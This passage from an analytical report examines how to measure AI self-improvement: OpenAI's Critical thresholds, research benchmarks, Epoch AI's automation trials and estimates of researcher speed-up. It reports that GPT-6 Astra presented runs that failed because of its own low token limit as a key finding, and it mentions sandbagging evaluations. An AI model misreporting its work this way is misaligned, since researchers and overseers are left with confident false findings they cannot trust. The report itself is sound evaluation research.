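| Critical (lagging indicator) | Cause a generational improvement, such as o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months | The same |

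The High level is a version of claim B, that AI makes researchers faster. OpenAI describes the Critical level as recursive self-improvement, but it differs somewhat from claim C. A laboratory that worked at a steady five times its 2024 pace for a year would meet the threshold even if no step took less time than the one before. Gains could also compound from a low starting point for some time before the pace reached five times that of 2024.

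The framework gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, so the 2024 step must have taken about 20 weeks. That is roughly the time between the full o1 in December 2024 and the public release of o3 in April 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1, so a Critical pace would be about 4.4 points every four weeks. OpenAI's models gained 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 4.4 points every 17 weeks. By this measure OpenAI was moving at about 1.2 times the reference pace. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true figure could be a good deal higher, but probably not five. (This is only one way to apply the threshold. OpenAI doesn't say how it would measure a generation, and the index values stop short of GPT-6 Astra.)

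OpenAI would also have to show that the model caused the faster progress, which means subtracting whatever came from buying more chips.

A bigger problem with the lagging indicator is that it would come late. Three months at the Critical pace would produce roughly three generational steps, or 13 points on the index, which is more than OpenAI's models gained in the 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company would therefore confirm that it had crossed the Critical threshold only after a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace. The risk the framework identifies at this level is that new abilities could appear faster than its oversight can handle.

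The leading indicator should give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't define a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, points out that models are already superhuman in some narrow ways, so OpenAI needs to say what would make this level different. The essay calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in continuing development.

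### How OpenAI has rated its models

OpenAI rated o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex below High for self-improvement, although it had called GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself". The two statements are compatible, since a model can debug its own training run without meeting the High threshold, which is to help every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would.

According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first time an OpenAI model had reached that level in any category. Critical capability in cybersecurity involves finding and exploiting serious flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The results of such work can be checked, so success at it is weak evidence about research ability.

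The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is closer to what the High threshold describes, but people had to step in so often that it is doubtful whether it counts as a "highly performant mid-career" assistant.

Outsiders have had little influence on these ratings. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement that was unlikely to pose a danger by automating AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. According to the critical essay, the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but none for self-improvement.

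### Four tests from the system cards

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The self-improvement part of these cards has relied on a handful of tests. The early results below come from different models, so the rows don't form a trend.

| Test | What the model has to do | An early result |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Reproduce a machine-learning paper by writing all the code from scratch | o1 earned 26.6% of the marks on three papers; people with or studying for PhDs earned 41.4% |
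| MLE-bench | Enter past machine-learning competitions | o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of them |
| OpenAI PRs | Make a code change that an OpenAI employee once made | o3 succeeded on 44% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Diagnose a past problem that held up OpenAI's own staff | GPT-5 solved about 2% |

For PaperBench, OpenAI chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. It worked with the researchers who wrote them to break each replication into small items, 8,316 in all, and a model grades the result against that list. The human participants had 48 hours. Reproducing a paper takes skill because papers leave out many details. But somebody else has already chosen the question, found a method and discovered that it works, and that last step often takes the most resources. A newer model may also have seen the papers, or other people's code for them, during training.

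MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The organisers of each contest supply the data, the goal and the scoring rule. Most of the contests involve fairly small models, for jobs such as classifying images, so succeeding in them is quite different from making a better GPT. Winning solutions to old contests are also often online.

"PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. The model gets the code as it was before the change and a description written by a person, and hidden tests check whether its version works. Because the code belongs to OpenAI, the answers are less likely to have leaked into the training data. The evaluation doesn't measure whether a model can recognize that a change is needed, and code that passes every hidden test can still be hard to maintain.

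OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the most revealing of the four. It contains 20 problems, each of which delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The model gets the code and the records of what happened, and has to diagnose the problem, which might be a subtle bug or a training run that got worse for no obvious reason. GPT-5 scored 2%, which is less than half of one problem, so the score must be an average over repeated attempts in which it occasionally got one right.

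GPT-5 could still have been useful to researchers despite its low score. The set contains only problems that held up OpenAI's staff for a day or more, so a model could fail all of them and still save people hours on ordinary bugs. A very high score would be more informative, because it would mean that models can solve problems that delay whole projects. Even then, the models would not have had to find the problems, because someone at OpenAI had already noticed each one and worked out that it had an explanation. The set would also leave out a project that lost three months because its central idea was bad.

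All four tests have answers that someone knew in advance. They cover much of a research engineer's weekly work, but none requires the model to decide what to investigate.

### Optimisation tasks

Optimisation tasks are a little closer to real research because nobody knows the best possible answer. The tester supplies a working program and a score, and the participant tries to improve the score by any permitted method.

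METR published an early set of seven research engineering tasks in November 2024. People and AI agents worked under the same conditions, on a machine with up to six high-end GPUs. Given two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. Given eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead, and given 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents. The models quickly found the easy improvements and then got stuck, while the people kept learning about the problem.

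By November 2026 that advantage had mostly gone. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Those people were not necessarily the best in the field, or as familiar with the task as an OpenAI specialist would be. Still, two years earlier the models had clearly lost to people at the longer time limits.

One task METR now uses is Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest, as it explains in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

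This contest is a small-scale version of AI research. A faster run means a higher efficiency term in effective compute, at least for a tiny model, and the ideas behind it sometimes work on larger models too. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, became known through this contest, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train a very large model. Many other tricks that save a few seconds probably do nothing at a larger scale. A laboratory that wants to spend $100 million on a training run needs to know which tricks will still work, but it can't learn that from a contest score.

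*MLS-Bench* (2026) is meant to close this gap. Its tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, and each requires a better method for one research question. The rules forbid shortcuts such as making the model bigger or changing the shared training procedure, so any gain has to come from the new method. The benchmark then tests the method in several settings, with experiments at sizes chosen to show whether it will still work at larger scale. It also compares the results with strong human methods, including the best published ones that its makers could reproduce. A high score would be much better evidence of useful research than a fast run in one fixed contest, though the tester still chooses the research question.

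### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good choice of task because METR's staff design evaluations themselves and can tell whether they would want to use the result.

METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But the same report says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

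Those two findings can both be true, despite seeming contradictory, if a design can meet the bar by being competent but has to offer more to be useful. One of the findings may also have lost some context as it passed through two news reports. An evaluation could have clear instructions and a working scorer and still measure something that METR already knows how to measure. If so, models have learned within a year to produce respectable designs but haven't yet produced an idea that METR wanted. The lack of wanted ideas matters more for self-improvement, because a laboratory gains little from competent proposals that nobody wants to carry out.

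In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September evaluations used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which consists of arguments with ratings. The skill matters for AI research because researchers constantly have to judge arguments before there is data to settle them. But people supply the ratings, so a model that disagrees with them loses marks even when it is right, and nobody can run the argument to check.

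METR also has a task called Sunlight, described in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. For that evaluation, though, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and used its own tests as a supplement. That seems reasonable, because METR wanted to know about AI research at Anthropic, and a model's score on a short test doesn't show how the staff use the model or what else slows them down.

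Other groups have started to test research judgement separately. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research taste, roughly the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing.

### Giving an agent the whole project

A more direct test is to give an agent a real research question and leave it to work alone. It is hard to find a question with a known answer that the model can't have read. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* solves this with what it calls shadow evaluations. The team took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and gave agents the same research questions, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

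The agents completed all the engineering without human help. They still made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the reviewers clearly rejected both papers. The team repeated the test with a second model and different agent software and saw the same kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged how good a result has to be before it is worth publishing.
- When the research design turned out to have a flaw, they responded without much imagination.
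- They were bad at backing out of dead ends.
- They kept poor track of how much time and compute they had left.
- They drifted away from their instructions over the course of the project.

Two papers is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may not be neutral judges of someone else's attempt at it. But the pattern is hard to explain as ordinary weakness at long tasks, since the same agents managed days of engineering. It also suggests why benchmarks make agents look more capable. In most benchmarks, the tester has removed the dead ends in advance by choosing a problem that has a solution and a score that rises as the agent approaches it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the article that accompanied the study, argues that success on such narrow, verifiable tasks had led people to speculate that recursive self-improvement was close.

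In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. He reports that early results suggest AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

Epoch AI has also tested models on work that its employees do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff, who know exactly what they want from this work, judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The work includes running small experiments on AI models, though not all of it is AI research.

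In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first among six models, each meeting an average of 65% of the items on the grading list (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. If a person had submitted the models' work on any of the remaining tasks, it would have needed revision or been discarded.

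Automation can lag far behind a model's score on individual items, so 65% does not mean two-thirds of the way to automation. If a piece of work has ten items and a model gets each one right 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in about 1% of attempts (0.65 to the power of 10). If the figure for each item rises to 95%, it will get all ten right in about 60% of attempts. A long period of improvement can therefore bring almost no automation before a modest further gain brings a lot. Real mistakes are not independent, and the last few items are often the hard ones, which would delay the jump.

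One of Astra's mistakes shows what the missing items can look like. In a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs never returned an answer. A person might easily do that too, but Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do. The code ran and the numbers were real, so an automatic scorer that checked only whether the experiment had finished would not have detected the wrong conclusion. If a laboratory let such a model run hundreds of experiments unsupervised, it could end up with many false findings that were stated confidently.

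The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 studied many of Epoch AI's graphics but then put far too much information into its own.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models and got much the same result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

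If testers keep removing the tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the remaining ones may barely move while the amount of automated work grows. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In February, when an Epoch AI researcher first tried to automate his job, the models failed every task he gave them.

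### Will judgement catch up?

Nearly everyone who has tested models on open-ended research agrees that models are worse at it than at programming. People disagree about what this means for the next few years. Some think models' research judgement is improving along with their other abilities but is further behind. Others think judgement is a different kind of ability, and that weak judgement will hold research back after models have taken over the rest of the work.

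The case for the first view rests mostly on the trend. METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose from clearly below the bar to around it in a year, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks as well as on checkable ones. Epoch AI saw AI fail at everything in February but achieve real automation of one small task by October. People also have a long record of naming something AI could not do shortly before it did it.

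The case for the second view starts from the training method. RL needs many attempts and a quick way to score them, and neither is available for research judgement. Nobody is going to use RL in this way on projects like those in the shadow evaluations, where each attempt takes six days and $3,000 of compute. Sixty-four attempts at a single question would cost $192,000. A training set of 48,000 questions, the number of maths problems that Cheng and colleagues used for their small models, would cost about $9 billion, and a human expert would have to read three million papers to say which were good.

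To save time and compute, a developer could train a model on much smaller experiments that finish in minutes. It could also train a model to predict which of two ideas worked in old experiments whose results are known. OpenAI presumably has records of thousands of failed ideas, which hardly anyone publishes. But a model trained on small experiments may learn which ideas work at a small scale, and one trained on old results may learn the preferences of last year's researchers. Developers could avoid this problem if skills learned on work that can be checked carried over to research, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

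Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who will soon join the University of California, Berkeley, leans sceptical. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. Kapoor co-writes the newsletter that published the article on shadow evaluations, so his opinion and that study shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. He was also fairly cautious, commenting on what models can do now without forecasting that they will stay this way.

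Models' judgement still seems to be improving, but there is no good evidence that it is improving as fast as their programming. METR estimates that time horizons on checkable tasks double in under four months, but it has no comparable figure for judgement. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be extrapolated, because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are or how far above the bar a good researcher would be. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing benchmarks and other data are not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.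 It adds that most of what outsiders know comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

By Amdahl's law, the gap matters more the larger the share of research time that goes to judgement. If choosing questions and interpreting results takes a fifth of researchers' time, help with everything else could make them at most five times as fast, and if it takes half, at most twice as fast. Reaching the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold would then require models that are also good at judgement, or many more chips.

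## Measuring how much faster researchers work

OpenAI's researchers now delegate much of their coding and debugging to agents but still make most of the judgements themselves. Measuring their labour speed-up requires comparing how fast they work with AI and without it.

Nobody can observe how much a researcher who used AI for a month would have done in that month without it, so every method has to use something else as the comparison.

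| Method | Substitute for the missing month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which tasks people do with AI and which without | Expensive, and many people now refuse to work without AI |
| Staff survey | People guess how they would have managed without AI | People guess badly |
| Records of agent use | None | The company learns how much AI its staff use, but not what they gain from it |
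| Transcript analysis | An AI model guesses how long each logged task would have taken a person | The logs contain only tasks that people chose to give to AI |

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers (people who work on software that anyone may use and change) worked through real issues, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Platformer reports that they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

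The developers expected AI to make them about 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower with it.

For example, an issue that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of 119 ÷ 80, or about 1.5.

The slowdown is a poor guide to what happens at OpenAI today. The sample was only sixteen people, most of whom had used Cursor for less than 50 hours, and one who had used it for longer did well with it. The models were also far weaker than current ones.

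The misjudgement still matters because most later evidence about AI laboratories relies on self-reports from staff. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared estimated and measured gains for the same people on the same measure, so nobody knows whether the factor of 1.5 has grown or shrunk since. People with a year's experience of agents may judge them better, but they also give agents more work that they never do by hand, so they can't easily compare the two ways of working.

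### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a follow-up later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that it could no longer rely on the method. It still concluded that newer models were speeding developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

The main problem was selection. Some developers declined to take part, and others kept particular tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other five, so the whole job takes 12.5 hours instead of 20, a speed-up of 1.6. If she leaves the five faster tasks out of the trial, it will show no speed-up.

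Parallel work caused another problem. A developer might start agents on three tasks and come back two hours later to find all three finished. A trial that times each task separately would record two hours for each, which could count as a slowdown if each task would have taken less time by hand.

Some posts described the follow-up as evidence of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned against this reading because METR itself considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result. The selection problem will probably get worse, because the more AI helps, the less willing people are to work without it, and the more METR would have to pay them to do so.

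Transcripts of people's work with agents are a much cheaper source of evidence. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff had run in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold for one person to 13-fold for another.

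METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true gains were substantially lower. People give agents the tasks that agents are good at, and the rest of the job doesn't get faster. If the assisted tasks used to fill half of someone's week and now go 13 times faster, the whole week's work goes only 1.9 times faster. The gain is smaller still if some of the tasks weren't worth doing.

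### What OpenAI counted

In a report of 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its intern goal. The report mostly uses company records. In the table, inputs are what OpenAI spends, activities are what its staff or agents do, and results are what they achieve.

| Figure | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use by the median researcher, at API prices | Over $600 a day | Input |
| Agent use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 a day | Input |
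| Agent running time | 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday | Input |
| Experiments per person running them | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Activity |
| High-level planning | A minimal share of the text agents write | Activity |
| Requests for help in a main technical support channel | Falling during 2026 | Activity |
| Success at tasks that researchers delegate | Generally rising from January to July | Result, for single tasks |
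| Successful tasks worth 4–8 hours of human work | Over half needed human intervention | Result, for single tasks |

No row measures the result that matters most, which is how many research improvements ended up in a new model.

The dollar figures are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, and OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. The figures also change whenever OpenAI changes its prices. Heavy spending can mean either that agents are doing valuable work or that they are cheap enough for people to use wastefully. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much, but almost certainly did not become 13 times as productive, so output from these tools can grow much faster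 than productivity.

"Researcher" is also a broad term here. OpenAI applies it to everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### Why 3.1 agent-workdays is not a 3.1-fold speed-up

OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced, though Kahn described it as more than three days of research output for every day that a human works. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including time from subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of its job.

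Even if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of human work, the speed-up would be 4.1 rather than 3.1, because the researcher's own day of work adds to the agents' 3.1 days.

A hypothetical researcher works an eight-hour day while her agents run for a total of 24.8 hours. The agents spend half of that time on failed attempts and the other half on work that would have taken her five hours. She spends two hours writing instructions and checking the results, which leaves six hours for her own work. She therefore gets through 11 hours' worth of work in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.4. If a faster model had done the same work in half the time, OpenAI's figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55, but her speed-up would stay the same.

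An agent's running time can also understate the gain, because it sometimes finishes in ten minutes what would take a person an afternoon.

Checking agents' work takes more time as they produce more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff who skip the reading save time but risk missing mistakes.

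The 3.1 figure is also a total for the whole research organisation, and use is uneven. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than ten times as much as the median one, so a fairly small group may account for much of the running time.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that median use had reached $2,400 a day in October, and that running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. In about two months, the median researcher's use had quadrupled in dollar terms and running time had nearly doubled, but the labour speed-up surely did not grow as much as either.

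### Experiments, plans and finished tasks

The number of experiments per person may be a closer measure of progress, but OpenAI's computing capacity also grew considerably over the same period. Researchers who had always lacked the chips to test all their ideas would have run more experiments in 2026 even without agents. OpenAI could partly separate the two causes by publishing the number and size of experiments run for a fixed amount of compute. It would still need to know how many were worth running, since an agent makes it easy to launch 20 variations when three would have answered the question.

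OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained tiny. This agrees with the tests in which models were weak at choosing and designing research, but it is only rough evidence because OpenAI measured the categories in tokens. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the code for a project may run to thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if agents did a lot of it.

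Interviews in the November report are better evidence of who came up with the ideas. Staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

Researchers at OpenAI are asking colleagues for help less often, which is indirect evidence that they are saving time. Several teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions, so agents have probably been answering them. That saves time for both the person who is stuck and the expert who would have helped.

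OpenAI's success rates are its most useful figures because they measure whether the agents' work succeeded. They come from an AI classifier that judges each session, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, The Rundown AI reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

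The speed-up from a given success rate depends heavily on how long the researcher spends instructing the agent and checking its work. The table shows the speed-up on a hypothetical task that takes three hours by hand, assuming that the researcher does it herself from scratch whenever the agent fails.

| Time spent on instructions and checking | 23% of attempts succeed | 46% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
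| 20 minutes | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| 60 minutes | 0.91 | 1.15 |

In the bottom row, an agent that succeeds 23% of the time slows the researcher down. Something similar may have happened to METR's developers in 2025. The same researcher gains 15% once the success rate doubles, even if she still spends an hour on each task. These numbers are a little too pessimistic, because real failures often leave something usable behind and an intervention can rescue a failing attempt.

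### Asking the staff

Anthropic has published more estimates from its own staff than OpenAI has.

| Date | Respondents | Self-reported productivity, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| November 2025, on Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20, all heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
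| March 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview | 130, in a poll on Slack | About 4 times |

These rows don't support a trend line, because Anthropic surveyed different groups each time and two of the groups were tiny. But a rise from 1.5 to 4 in seven months is large enough that some of it is probably real.

METR criticised one of these surveys in May 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cited its staff's answers as evidence that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, its questions were badly framed, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had given METR the full list of questions and details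 of its follow-up with respondents, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

Even a large, careful survey can get an inflated answer if it doesn't specify what "more productive" means. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on data analysis and 20 on everything else. AI halves the time she needs for the analysis, and she spends the ten hours she saves on interactive dashboards. The dashboards would have taken her 60 hours without AI, but they are worth only as much to the project as 14 hours of her old work.

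- If Anthropic asks how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI, the answer is 20 + 20 + 60 = 100 hours, which is 2.5 times a 40-hour week.
- If it asks how much more valuable her week was, the answer is 54 hours' worth of her old work in 40 hours, or 1.35 times.

She answered both questions honestly, but only the second answer matters for research progress. This kind of work is common at Anthropic. In the August 2025 survey, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.

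METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. In one of those questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

Some evidence suggests that even the answers about value are too high. Respondents thought that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, around when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though in a different group of people. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates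 of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

In its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, agents multiply each person's contribution by 10 ÷ 6, or 1.7. But output rarely grows in proportion to team size, because people wait for one another and duplicate work. If a team's output grows only with the square root of its size, the same answer implies a speed-up of 1.3. Questions like this at least make people consider what they would give up for agents, though respondents didn't have to make the trade.

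### Estimates of 1.5 and 2.5

Ryan Greenblatt disputed Anthropic's fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in spring 2026. Under the strict test he proposed, the figure would be correct only if Anthropic were indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as programming.

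Greenblatt found that very unlikely. His own guess was a speed-up of about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering, which he based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees and on using the models. He called it a guess of low confidence and low precision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been cautious too. In February he estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, at a time when the company's 16 surveyed staff reported a median of 2. (He may have meant overall progress, which also depends on compute and so rises more slowly than the speed of researchers.)

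In July Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher number by starting from code instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa puts at a half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.8 times.

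The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as ideas or discussion. Kwa varied how easily code can replace that work, and the result stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. It changed little because people choose how much code to write. If extra code were nearly useless without more ideas, researchers would spend the time they saved on ideas, and the amount of code would not have risen eightfold. If code and other work were needed in a fixed ratio and coding took half of all time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code.

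That argument holds only if researchers spend their time sensibly, and perhaps they don't. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a lot of barely useful software that they would never have written by hand, and coding with agents can be more fun than the alternatives. AI also writes longer code. In the 2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the margin of error was wide. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8, and allowing for the fact that AI helps more with unimportant code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagree.

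The choice of β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before agents, can explain much of the gap between 1.55 and 2.5. Greenblatt's guess was for the spring, and in the first quarter Anthropic's code output was 5.8 times its old level. With that figure, Kwa's formula gives a speed-up of 2.4 if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and 1.55 if they spent a quarter of it. Anthropic could largely settle the disagreement by publishing how its researchers spent their time before agents.

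Nothing comparable exists for OpenAI. A speed-up of between 1.3 and 2.5 times would fit most of the evidence from both companies up to the summer, and agents have improved since then.

### What a better measurement at OpenAI would need

OpenAI would first have to ask many of the same people the same questions about value every few months. METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, instead of the people using the tools. A manager sees whether a project finished early and may have less of a stake in how clever the agents seem.

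It would also need a comparison that staff would tolerate. METR has suggested asking people what payment they would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, and then taking the tools away from some of them. OpenAI releases a new model every month or two, so it could instead give each one to a random half of its research teams a few weeks early and compare the teams' work. Nobody would have to go without AI, and the trial would measure whether each model speeds up research more than the last one did. If four successive models each made teams 15% faster, teams would end up working about 1.75 times as fast. But a few weeks is a short time in research, and teams that share code would also share some of the benefit.

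To measure how much faster its researchers work, OpenAI would have to count successful ideas, which it already defines as those that work at scale and become part of a core training run. It could report how many of these improvements each team produces, how much compute each one saves, and how much compute the team used to find it. OpenAI's November report lists lines of code, experiments and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as outputs, but code and experiments are measures of activity, and the index rises when OpenAI buys more chips.

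Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs, along with data on oversight and compute use. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, based partly on Claude's own ratings. This share doesn't measure how much faster researchers work. If the work Claude led took people no time and nothing else changed, they would work 1.35 times as fast. Supervising that work lowers the figure, but people also get help with much of the rest, which raises it.

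Outsiders would have to check the results, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how they could. METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on compute, headcount, benchmarks and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

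However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of that evidence could have helped competitors, which is a legitimate reason to withhold it. A similar team at OpenAI would need the same access and an advance agreement about which numbers it could publish.

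## Working out how much faster progress has become, and why

If researchers work 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast, the progress speed-up (how many times faster capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period) is usually smaller than this labour speed-up. Researchers' work is only one of the things that make a model better, and the others may be growing no faster than before.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does the conversion in reverse. She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and works out how much faster the company's researchers must be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the estimate and saw only the public version.

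### How much labour it takes to double progress

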